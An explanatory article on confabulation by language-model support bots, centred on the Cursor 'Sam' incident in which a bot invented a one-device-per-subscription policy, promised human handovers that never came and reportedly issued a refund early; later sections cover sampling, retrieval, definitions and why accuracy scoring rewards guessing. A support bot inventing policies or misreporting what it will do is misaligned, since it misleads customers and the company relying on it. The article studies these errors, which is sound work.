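# Confabulation in large language models: plausible, fluent and wrong answers in customer service

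## How a support bot produces an answer

A support bot is a language model that answers customers in a company's name, usually with access to the company's documents and sometimes to its systems. Such a bot occasionally gives a specific, well-written answer that is false but worded as confidently as a true one. This error is called confabulation, and it happens when the model lacks the true answer or fails to reach it. Journalists and many researchers use the looser word hallucination, which covers nearly any false or unsupported output.

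### The Cursor case

A well-known example comes from Anysphere, the company behind the AI programming assistant Cursor. In April 2025 some Cursor users noticed that moving from one computer to another logged them out. They wrote to customer support and got an emailed reply from "Sam" saying that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*. According to the policy, as quoted by Fisher (2025) in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, Cursor was meant to work with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

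Sam was a bot, and the policy did not exist. One user described the exchange on Reddit, where other customers took the rule for a real decision by the company. Programmers with several machines would have had to pay for several subscriptions. One customer who ran ten machines at once announced a cancellation that day, and the user who had started the thread also left.

The company replied about three hours later, when the story was already spreading. NDTV's *AI Gone Wild* reproduces the reply and attributes it to Michael Truell, a co-founder. Truell wrote that customers were free to use Cursor on multiple machines and that Sam's email was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He added that Anysphere had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was checking whether the change had ended some of them. The change turned out to have caused the logouts, and the company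 began to label the support emails that its AI writes. In *How to get a human reply*, a later thread on Cursor's forum, customers describe answers from "Cursor's AI Support Assistant".

Nobody has published a count of the cancellations. The false rule does seem to have reached more than one person, since a New York Times passage in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* has the bot alerting "several customers" to it. The same record describes the policy as having no basis in any real company change. That is right about the policy but a little misleading about the logouts, which had a real and fairly dull technical cause. The customers had a true observation and a false explanation that fitted it. (Sam was not the first bot to do this: Air Canada had already had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot misinformed about refunds.)

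The database lists the developer of Sam's underlying model as unknown. Without the bot's instructions and documents, nobody outside Anysphere can retrace how it produced that particular rule, but how bots can produce such rules in general is much better understood.

### Tokens and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates this with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A well-trained model should give "jumps" the highest probability after "The quick brown fox". When the model runs again with "jumps" added to the text, it should give "over" the highest probability.

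A whole answer comes from repeating that step. If $x$ is everything in the model's input and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the answer is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Every token, once written, becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. An early token therefore constrains everything after it.

Suppose a bot has written "Cursor is designed to work with", and the model gives "one" a 50% probability of coming next, "multiple" 30% and "any" 20% (figures invented for illustration). The software around the model then picks a token at random in those proportions, a step called sampling. One customer gets "one", and the next customer, asking the same question, may get "multiple". After "one", the words "device per subscription" follow naturally, and so does a reason for the rule. The resulting sentence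 is as fluent as a true one because the same procedure produces both.

Operators can make the draw less random with a setting called temperature. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With $T = 0.5$, "one" rises from 50% to about 66%. As $T$ approaches zero, the software takes the most likely token each time. In this example that would make matters worse, because every customer would hear about the one-device rule. A low temperature makes answers more consistent, which helps only when the most likely answer is also true. Two customers with the same problem may still get different answers, because a differently worded question is a different $x$ and yields different probabilities.

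### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Training begins from random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next token better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the text:

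$$-\sum_{j} \log p(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the token that came next in the training text a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of 0.01. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence in the training text changes the weights in the same way as a true one.

The result is a base model, which continues text. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model is generally not yet fit for practical use. On a company's help desk, it might well continue a customer's complaint with a second complaint from another customer, because forum threads follow that pattern.

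Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models, describes two common steps. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with suitable responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* stresses that the model is still learning to predict the next token in this step, only from different text. In preference tuning, each example contains an instruction, a response that the developers want and one that they reject, and training shifts probability towards the response they want.

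The direct reply, courteous tone and short explanation of why things are as they are, which customers recognise as the voice of a help desk, come in large part from this second stage. The model generally writes this way, whether or not it has any information on which to base its answer in the case at hand.

### Weights and supplied text

A fact in a bot's answer can come from the model's weights, which retain much of what the training text contained, or from text that the operator puts into the input along with the question.

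The weights are a poor source for a company's own rules. They stop changing when training ends, so they contain nothing about last week's change to the login system, and a small company's policies may hardly appear in the training text at all. The weights are a better source for general patterns. Many software licences tie a subscription to one device, so a one-device rule is a likely continuation for a model trained on many such licences. Sam's policy may have come from this pattern, though this is a guess.

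Companies therefore supply the facts themselves. In retrieval, a search system finds passages in the company's documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then computes its next-token probabilities from its weights and the supplied passages together. Its output doesn't show which words are based on the passages and which on the weights. An answer is grounded if the supplied documents support every claim in it.

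In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), LinkedIn's engineers tested several versions of a support bot built on GPT-4o-mini, using anonymised past conversations and invented edge cases. A second model, GPT-4.1, marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained any factual claim that could not be traced to the retrieved articles. Three versions relied on retrieval alone, including two in which the model could call the search tool itself. In these versions, 4.8–6.2% of answers were marked as hallucinated, compared with fewer than 0.1% in the full system.

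LinkedIn's engineers attribute the result to explicit constraints that put the retrieved articles first and limit the use of what the model learned in training. This fits the account above, since the basic versions were given articles and still added material from elsewhere. The result deserves some caution because it comes from simulations judged by a model, which checked whether the articles supported each answer rather than whether the answer was true. That test passes answers that repeat an out-of-date article and fails answers that add a correct fact from the model's training.

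### The chain around the model

The model is only one part of a support bot. Companies seldom publish details of the other parts, but the British government has done so for GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions about official guidance. GOV.UK Chat is not a commercial help desk, but it has much the same parts as one. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the official record of the system, describes a version from autumn 2025 built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which the government used without further training.

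A question first passes through a simple filter that rejects it if it contains something like a phone number or a card number. The model then sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a query about guidance. If it is a query about guidance, the software converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for close matches in a store of about 700,000 passages, cut from roughly 100,000 web pages. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a further step that re-orders the matches so that current and more relevant kinds of page come first.

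The model's input now holds the passages, the question and a set of standing instructions, which tell the model to base its answer only on GOV.UK guidance and to ignore its training data. The instruction to ignore training data is just more text in the input. It shifts the probabilities, often by a lot, but it cannot remove anything from the weights, which the model also needs to write English. The developers do not treat the instruction as a guarantee, and a language model checks the draft's tone and quality and looks for advice that the bot should not give. The user then sees the answer, with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them. Where the guidance covers only part of a question, the bot gives a partial answer.

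Many commercial bots also have a handover, which passes the customer to a member of staff. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a deployed customer-service system in which ordinary program code enforces the rules for handover and limits how often the bot may ask for clarification. The model decides what to do only within those limits. Code enforces such rules because a model can offer a handover without one taking place. In *Cursor Support Email Replies*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a customer reports that Sam promised a connection to a human but nothing followed. A second customer waited a week after a similar promise, and also complains that Sam had issued a refund too early, so by then the bot could apparently act on accounts.

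Any of these steps can fail, and retrieval often fails by returning the wrong passage or none. Any checks on Sam's answer failed to stop the one-device rule from reaching the customer.

### Generated and scripted replies

Older support bots, which use menus or scripts, only choose from replies that people wrote in advance, so they cannot state a policy that is not in those replies. They can still choose the wrong reply, so a customer who asks about logouts may get instructions for resetting a password or the rules for a different subscription. A reply may also be wrong or out of date, in which case whoever wrote it made the mistake.

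A generating bot composes its answers rather than choosing them from a list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible sequences of just twenty tokens, and the model gives every one of them some probability, however small. Nearly all are gibberish, but the readable ones include the company's true policy, many false policies and many policies that belong to other companies. Nobody at the company has read or approved these sequences. Anysphere's bot could email a customer the one-device rule without anyone at the company having written it, because the rule was a likely enough sequence of words to follow the customer's question.

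Some companies have gone back to prepared replies for this reason and use language models only for supporting tasks. *Staged Linguistic Seeding* (2026) describes a telephone hotline where the system generates nothing while a customer is on the line. Beforehand, people write a recipe for each approved answer, GPT-4.1-mini turns the recipe into many variant wordings, and a person keeps or drops each one. During the call, the software runs a single search over this material. The designers wanted to make answers predictable and avoid the delay of about a second that generation adds on a voice line. Calls can still be transferred to a human agent.

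Going back to prepared replies also brings back the problem of poor matches. *RAL2M* (2026), which proposes a system of the same general type with a language model as the matcher, finds that such systems frequently return a verified reply that fits the question poorly, which it calls "judgment hallucination". The customer can still be misinformed, for example by a correct refund rule for the wrong kind of ticket. Often, though, a poor match is easy to notice because the reply is about something else. Sam's reply was about exactly what the customer had asked, which is part of why people believed it. A prepared list also contains no answer to a question that nobody foresaw, which is a large part of why companies turned to bots that generate their replies.

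The Cursor episode raises three questions. The first is what kind of error Sam's email was, since people also use the word "hallucination" for misread documents, bad arithmetic and many other mistakes. The second is why the error was so hard to tell from a correct answer, for customers and for any software that might have checked it. The third is how it differs from what a tired or badly briefed employee might have written instead, since human staff also tell customers things that are untrue.

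## What confabulation means

The word "confabulation", used here for errors like Sam's, comes from medicine. Some patients with damaged memories make false statements about their own lives without meaning to deceive anyone, and clinicians call these statements confabulations. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes a patient named Henry who has memory problems after damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry correctly says that he is married with four children, but he says he has been married for four months when it has been 30 years. When someone asks how he could have four children after four months, he answers that they are adopted, which is also false. The paper calls the adoption story a secondary confabulation because Henry produces it to defend the first one. Something similar can happen on a help desk when a customer disputes an invented rule and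 is given an invented reason for it.

### The clinical history

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described such statements in amnesic patients in the nineteenth century. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* describes how later clinicians classified them. In 1901 Bonhoeffer separated spontaneous confabulations, which are dream-like, from "confabulations of embarrassment", which seem to cover a gap in memory. Berlyne later made a similar distinction between "fantastic" confabulations and "momentary" ones, which build on real memories and tend to appear under questioning. In 1987 Kopelman revised the terms to "spontaneous" and "provoked", which most clinicians now use.

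The clinical debate is still open. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* lists four types rather than two, and stresses that patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* argues that some confabulations fit neither of Kopelman's two types. Defining confabulations as false is also a problem, because a patient with no real memory of an event may still describe it correctly by luck, as *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* points out. A support bot can also be right by luck. If it has no information about a refund period but writes "30 days", and this happens to be correct, the customer is well served and nobody records an error, although the bot produced the answer in the same way as a wrong one.

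People usually explain confabulation, in patients and in models, as the filling of gaps. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, a study of 16 amnesic patients, tested this by asking about things that do not exist, which is fairly close to asking a bot about a nonexistent policy. The confabulating patients showed no increased tendency to answer. Though the sample is small, this suggests that the popular comparison between patients and models may be wrong about the patients. The study also found that spontaneous and provoked confabulation can each occur without the other, and concluded that they are different disorders rather than degrees of one.

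### Kopelman's split as a measurement

*The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies Kopelman's split to a language model. In its reading, spontaneous confabulations are confident, elaborate and internally coherent, while provoked ones are shorter wrong answers to direct questions. It replaces three features of the patients' behaviour with quantities that a computer can calculate:

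- Confident delivery becomes token-level entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.
- Storytelling becomes an "elaboration ratio".
- Failed self-monitoring becomes the gap between the confidence that the model reports and its actual confidence.

The experiment used 200 answers to trivia questions from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with and without a written reasoning stage before the answer. Without reasoning, the model refused 69% of the time and its accuracy was 3%. With reasoning, it attempted every question, accuracy rose to 17%, and 66% of the answers were confabulations (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). A company that looked only at accuracy would see an improvement and miss that the bot, which used to refuse most questions, now made up most of its answers.

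The automatic labels agreed reasonably well with 50 that people had assigned by hand ($\kappa = 0.71$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). I would not rely on the percentages, which come from one very small model. The clinical labels also fit loosely, since every answer followed a question and so was provoked in the ordinary sense of the word. The measurements come closer to distinguishing long, assured falsehoods from short ones.

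### Three technical definitions

The broadest definition in official use comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), under which systems confabulate when they "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content". The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the system wrote earlier in the same context. The definition doesn't depend on the cause of the error, so a bot confabulates whether it copies a wrong price from a price list or makes one up. This breadth suits risk managers, who worry about customers acting on false information, but it is less useful to engineers because the two errors need different fixes.

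Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". By arbitrary they mean that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the random draws in sampling. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, despite identical instructions. A blog post of the same title by their Oxford research group, OATML, describes the practical test of asking again with a different seed to see whether the answer changes.

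Farquhar and colleagues' definition excludes errors with a more consistent cause, such as misconceptions learned from bad training text, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Their test also depends on the operator's settings. At a temperature near zero, the random seed hardly changes the answer, so a bot's invented answers would look stable even though the model has no more information.

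Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put the line somewhere else, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They first ask a question $Q$ in its original wording, $c_0$. If the answer is wrong, they ask again under a set of test conditions $\mathcal{V}(Q)$, which combines paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions and different sampling settings. With $c$ ranging over the original wording and all the test conditions, the question then gets one of three labels:

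$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{semantic illusion:}\quad & \exists c:\ \text{correct}(c) \\
\text{expressed uncertainty:}\quad & \forall c:\ \neg\,\text{correct}(c)\ \text{ and }\ \exists c:\ \text{uncertain}(c) \\
\text{confabulation:}\quad & \forall c:\ \neg\,\text{correct}(c)\ \text{ and }\ \neg\,\text{uncertain}(c)
\end{aligned}
$$

A semantic illusion is an error that is corrected under at least one condition. A confabulation is an error that persists under all of them, without the model ever admitting doubt. Kim and colleagues infer that the model has the relevant knowledge but misapplies it in a semantic illusion, while in a confabulation it lacks the knowledge or cannot access it.

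The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions and no supporting documents. The labels settled after about ten paraphrases. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" reduced confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%. How much a model confabulates, in this sense, therefore depends heavily on whether its instructions allow it to decline.

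The labels apply to questions rather than to single answers. For example, suppose a bot confidently tells a customer a false refund rule but answers "I'm not sure" under another test condition. If no condition produces the right rule, the question counts as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination, even though this customer saw no uncertainty.

A lucky guess can also pass for knowledge. If a model guesses with probability $p$ of being right each time, and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in $n$ attempts is

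$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the chance of at least one lucky correct answer is 65% in ten attempts and 96% in thirty. Luck matters less for trivia questions whose answers are names than for questions about refund periods, which come in a handful of round numbers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Adding more test conditions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so they treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge.

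### Where the definitions conflict

Farquhar and colleagues class the sotorasib answer as a confabulation because it varies. If the first answer was wrong, Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion, because another sampled answer corrects it. When a model repeats a misconception in every wording, Kim and colleagues call it a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues exclude it as a consistent error learned from training data. The table assumes that the first answer was wrong and that the model never expresses doubt.

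| What happens when someone asks again | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary and are never right | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Answers vary and are sometimes right | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| The same wrong answer, in every wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer in this wording, the right one in another | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |

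Some cases fit both definitions. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the function of a protein called STARD10 and got several incompatible answers, none matching the reference answer. If no rephrasing of the question helped, this would be a confabulation under both definitions.

The use of "confabulation" has drifted so far that researchers apply the same trick question in opposite ways. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues take the term "semantic illusion" from this example and contrast it with confabulation. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) use the same question as an example of how a model comes to confabulate.

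Other researchers define confabulation differently. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) says a model confabulates when it reconstructs an answer from patterns and does not recognise that the answer is wrong, but in practice counts every wrong answer that is not a refusal. On 784 questions, the model Qwen3-1.7B gave 402 wrong answers and 147 refusals. Kazei's software always chose the most likely token, so the seed test could not have been applied to these answers. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, restrict the word to invented facts about unknown entities. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* keeps the idea of arbitrary answers but adds insufficient knowledge as the cause. *Confabulation* (2024) treats it as a narrative impulse to make a coherent story out of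 incomplete information, and argues that this has some value. It may, but probably not for a customer asking about a refund.

Researchers don't use the word "hallucination" any more consistently. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with that word in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 35% of them the word meant a confident error, in 40% any factual error, in 21% a departure from a supplied document, and in 4% an inconsistency within an answer. Two papers can therefore count different things when they report hallucination rates for the same model. The audit also found that 15% of the papers concluded that the model needed outside knowledge, and that most of these had never checked whether rephrasing the question would be enough.

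Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Nineteen chose the availability of knowledge as one of the most important ways to sort these errors, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it. The respondents answered before seeing the proposed categories, which makes the result more credible, but 24 people are a small sample of a large field.

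For a help desk, the most useful definition of confabulation is still the plain one that fits Sam's email: a confident false answer in place of a true one that the model could not supply. This definition covers both arbitrary and stubborn inventions, but excludes several errors that look the same to a customer.

### Lies, bad sources and other errors

A liar has a belief about the truth and misrepresents it. Showing that a model lied would take evidence that it had the right answer available and gave a false one because something favoured the falsehood. An engineer could look for this by running the same refund question with and without an instruction to keep refunds low. If the false answer appears only with the instruction, ignorance is a poor explanation. (If a manager wrote the instruction in order to mislead customers, the deceit is the manager's.)

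Some philosophers prefer a third term, bullshit. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Harry Frankfurt's account, in which a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to rather than the facts or his beliefs about them. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its statements are true. The term may fairly describe how models produce text, but it can't be used to distinguish a right answer about a refund from a wrong one.

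If a model reproduces an error from its training text, de Boer and colleagues call the model misinformed and do not count the answer as a confabulation. The same reasoning applies to an outdated document. A bot that accurately reports last year's returns page gives a grounded but false answer, and the remedy is to replace the page.

Agreement with the user is harder to separate from confabulation. De Boer and colleagues note that leading questions make confident false answers more likely, much as eyewitnesses may "remember" broken glass after hearing that two cars smashed into each other. A customer's assumption can therefore trigger a confabulation. It can also lead the model to ignore information it would have used if the customer had asked neutrally, in which case the error comes from deferring to the customer rather than from lacking a fact.

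Confabulation also differs from a software fault. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) use the word "bug" only for software that does not run as its programmers intended. They argue that a chatbot's factual mistakes are typically not bugs, because developers build these systems to be right most of the time, which makes some mistakes inevitable. But a support bot also contains ordinary software, and a bug there can give the model a wrong order date.

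### Five replies to one refund question

Suppose a shop refunds unopened goods within 60 days, but the limit was 30 days until last spring. A customer writes that they bought a kettle 40 days ago, have not opened it, and assume it is too late for a refund. The correct answer is that they can get a full refund. The shop and the five replies below are invented, and all five replies are wrong.

| Reply | Likely error | Evidence needed |
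|---|---|---|
| "We take back kitchen appliances for 21 days only, for hygiene reasons." | Confabulation | The model's full input and the shop's documents, with no 21-day rule in either, and no outside source for one |
| "Our returns period is 30 days, so your order no longer qualifies." | Outdated document | A retrieval log that shows the old returns page in the input |
| "Yes, minus our 15% restocking fee." | Repetition of a false source | A source that states the same fee, such as a discount site, and signs that the model had access to it |
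| "You're right, 40 days is too late, I'm afraid." | Agreement with the customer | Repeated runs in which the answer follows whatever the customer assumes |
| "Your order arrived 400 days ago, outside our 60-day period." | Software fault | A log that shows the order system passing on the wrong date |

All five replies are confabulations by NIST's definition. Nobody could sort them with confidence from the wording alone. The 30-day reply is the hardest to sort because it could come from an old page in the input, an old page the model saw in training, or a guess, since 30 days is a very common returns period. The retrieval log shows only whether the page was in the input. Companies that rent a model usually cannot search its training text, so they often cannot tell whether the model learned the answer in training or guessed it.

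Classifying the 21-day reply under the narrower schemes requires further runs. If new seeds give 14, 21 and 45 days, the reply is arbitrary in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. If any new seed gives 60, Kim and colleagues would call the error a semantic illusion. If every run and every paraphrase gives 21, only Kim and colleagues would call it a confabulation. The tester also has to keep the retrieved passages fixed, because the test forbids adding information and a reworded question can bring up a different page.

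Sam's one-device rule resembles the 21-day reply. No known document contains the rule, so confabulation is the best available description. If the bot did give the rule to several customers, its answer was fairly stable, which fits Kim and colleagues' sense of the term a little better than Farquhar and colleagues', though this is a guess.

### Confabulation or hallucination

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, make the main case for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation". A hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They do make things up, and "confabulation" is the psychiatric term for doing that without recognising it. Smith and colleagues concede that the term is less familiar and less evocative. A psychologist's blog post, *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT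 and generative AI errors?*, adds that "hallucination" stigmatises people who do hallucinate. De Boer and colleagues also prefer "confabulation" for text, but find "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognition, where software sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. A telephone bot that transcribes speech and generates answers could make both kinds of error in one call.

The replacement has some of the same faults. It is also a medical term, and an essay on the site Globeistan objects that both words imply a malfunction, whereas the model is working as its makers designed it. Smith and colleagues list it as an advantage that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness, but this is hard to reconcile with Henry, who sincerely believes what he reports. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* also argues that the word presumes agency and a stance towards the truth that models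 do not have. De Boer and colleagues reasonably reply by limiting the likeness to observable behaviour and accepting that the mechanisms are fundamentally different. Even the behavioural likeness may be looser than it seems, since some patients did not fill gaps.

Pantsar and Fabry would give up all the mental metaphors. They argue that a metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because their parts can't be matched, or because the thing it borrows from is itself unclear. Confabulation could fail for the last reason, since clinicians still disagree about its types and causes. Their own phrase, "factual mistake", avoids these problems but covers too much. A help desk that labelled all five kettle replies as factual mistakes would know how many it had made, but not which ones a newer returns page would have prevented.

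## Why training leads models to guess

Language models can decline a question, but the ones that Kim and colleagues tested seldom expressed uncertainty until their instructions allowed it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for more context.

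Kalai and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, give two reasons why models guess. Pretraining makes some kinds of false statement likely even when the training text contains no errors. Developers then compare and select models by scores that treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses ranks higher than one that doesn't. Kalai and colleagues prove the first claim mathematically. The second is partly arithmetic, but it also depends on how developers behave, which is harder to test.

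### Writing a true text and recognising one

The theorem links a model's error rate when writing text to its error rate at the simpler task of judging whether a given text is true.

We can divide the set of all plausible texts into valid texts, $V$, and errors, $E$. For a help desk, $E$ would contain well-written false statements about refunds, but no gibberish. We assume, generously, that the training text contains only valid statements. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that a text it generates is in $E$.

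Now imagine an exam in which half of the items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are random picks from $E$. The task is to mark each item valid or invalid. Any language model can sit this exam without further training, because software can read off the probability $\hat{p}(x)$ that the model gives to a text $x$. The software marks $x$ valid if $\hat{p}(x)$ is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. Call the share of wrong marks $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, for "is it valid". Theorem 1 is then

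$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, $\delta$, is a mismatch between the model and its training text. If $T$ is the set of texts that the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$, then

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|,$$

where $\hat{p}(T)$ is the share of the model's own output that falls in $T$ and $p(T)$ is the share for the source of the training text. When both terms are small, the model errs in writing at least about twice as often as in judging.

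The proof handles two kinds of wrong mark separately. If the software marks a false text as valid, the model must generate that text with a probability above $1/|E|$. The same text comes up in the exam with a probability of only $1/(2|E|)$, because errors make up half of the items and are all equally likely. The text therefore adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

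Suppose instead that the software marks some valid texts as invalid, and that these make up 15% of the exam. Only half of the exam comes from the source of the training text, so they make up 30% of that source. The model gives all of them low probabilities, so if $\delta$ is small, about 30% of its own output is also low-probability texts. Hardly any of this output can be valid, because there are only $|V|$ valid texts and each low-probability one accounts for at most $1/|E|$ of the output. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be false, which is again twice the 15% share of the exam.

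The bound can be close to the actual error rate. Suppose the training text omits someone's date of birth, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the software marks every date invalid. This is correct for the 364 false dates but wrong for the true one. The true date makes up half of the exam, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. With $\delta$ at 0, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 363/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

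Spelling is different because it follows patterns that a model can learn. A model that separates well-spelled from misspelled texts has an $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ near zero, and under the theorem it can then write with hardly any spelling mistakes. Grammar and a polite tone also follow patterns, but a company's refund limit mostly doesn't, which is a large part of why a support bot's false answers are so well written.

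Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If too much or too little of the model's output fell in $T$, scaling the probabilities of all outputs in $T$ down or up together would reduce the penalty that pretraining minimises. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the absolute value of the penalty's slope with respect to this scaling, so training that has settled at a minimum should leave $\delta$ near zero. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration because it only has to hold at one cut-off.

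A model can also give wrong answers because it is poorly suited to the task, even when there is a pattern to learn. In the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process tokens rather than letters, which makes letters harder to count. Training on more documents about spelling would probably not help much.

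### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to "arbitrary facts", where nothing else in the training text helps to predict the answer. In this stylised setting, each question $c$ has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The model trains on $N$ examples, each a question with a reply. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by $N$. If $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$, then with a probability of at least 99%,

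$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear so often that almost none are mentioned only once, and models rarely get them wrong.

In the proof, the model's errors come from facts it never saw, not from forgetting facts it saw only once. The once-seen facts serve to estimate how many facts it never saw. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species that appear there only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of species not yet in the notebook.

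The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that the answer to an unseen question has no influence on training. The answer can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training has finished, so no training method can beat chance on it. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is close to $\text{sr}$, which shows that the bound could not be much higher. This model memorises every answer in the training text. On unseen questions, it abstains at the same rate as in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random.

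How close the bound is to 20% depends on the amount of data. With 100 million examples, the term with $N$ lowers the bound by 1.5 percentage points. With a million examples, it lowers the bound by nearly 12 points, and with ten thousand, by 90, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

The result is more useful as a warning about errors on one company's rules than as an estimate of how often they occur. A small firm's refund limit may appear on one public page, and the exceptions that staff apply may appear on none. A model without the company's documents would have to guess at most of these rules. But the theorem gives an average over a huge number of questions, not a rate for a particular firm. The bound is also weak unless there are many possible wrong answers. If a refund period could plausibly take only six values, $|E_c|$ is 5 and the second term alone lowers the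 bound by 40 percentage points.

Refund periods also follow patterns across companies. Suppose 40% of shops allow 30 days (an invented figure). A model that answers "30 days" for every shop it has no information about is wrong 60% of the time, far less often than when it guesses birthdays. Its errors are also more believable, because 30 days is the real rule at other shops. Sam's one-device rule looks like this sort of error.

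A calibrated base model answers "I don't know" roughly as often as such answers appear in its training text, and it still has to guess in the remaining cases. Adding more of these answers to the text would therefore reduce guessing only in proportion. People seldom write a web page to say that they don't know a shop's returns policy, so the training text probably contains few good examples.

### Scores that reward guessing

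Post-training could remove many of these guesses, and Kalai and colleagues accept that it has removed some. They argue that the rest persist because of how developers score models. The main score is usually accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability $q$ of being right. Answering scores $q$ points on average and abstaining scores zero, so answering is better even when $q$ is 1%.

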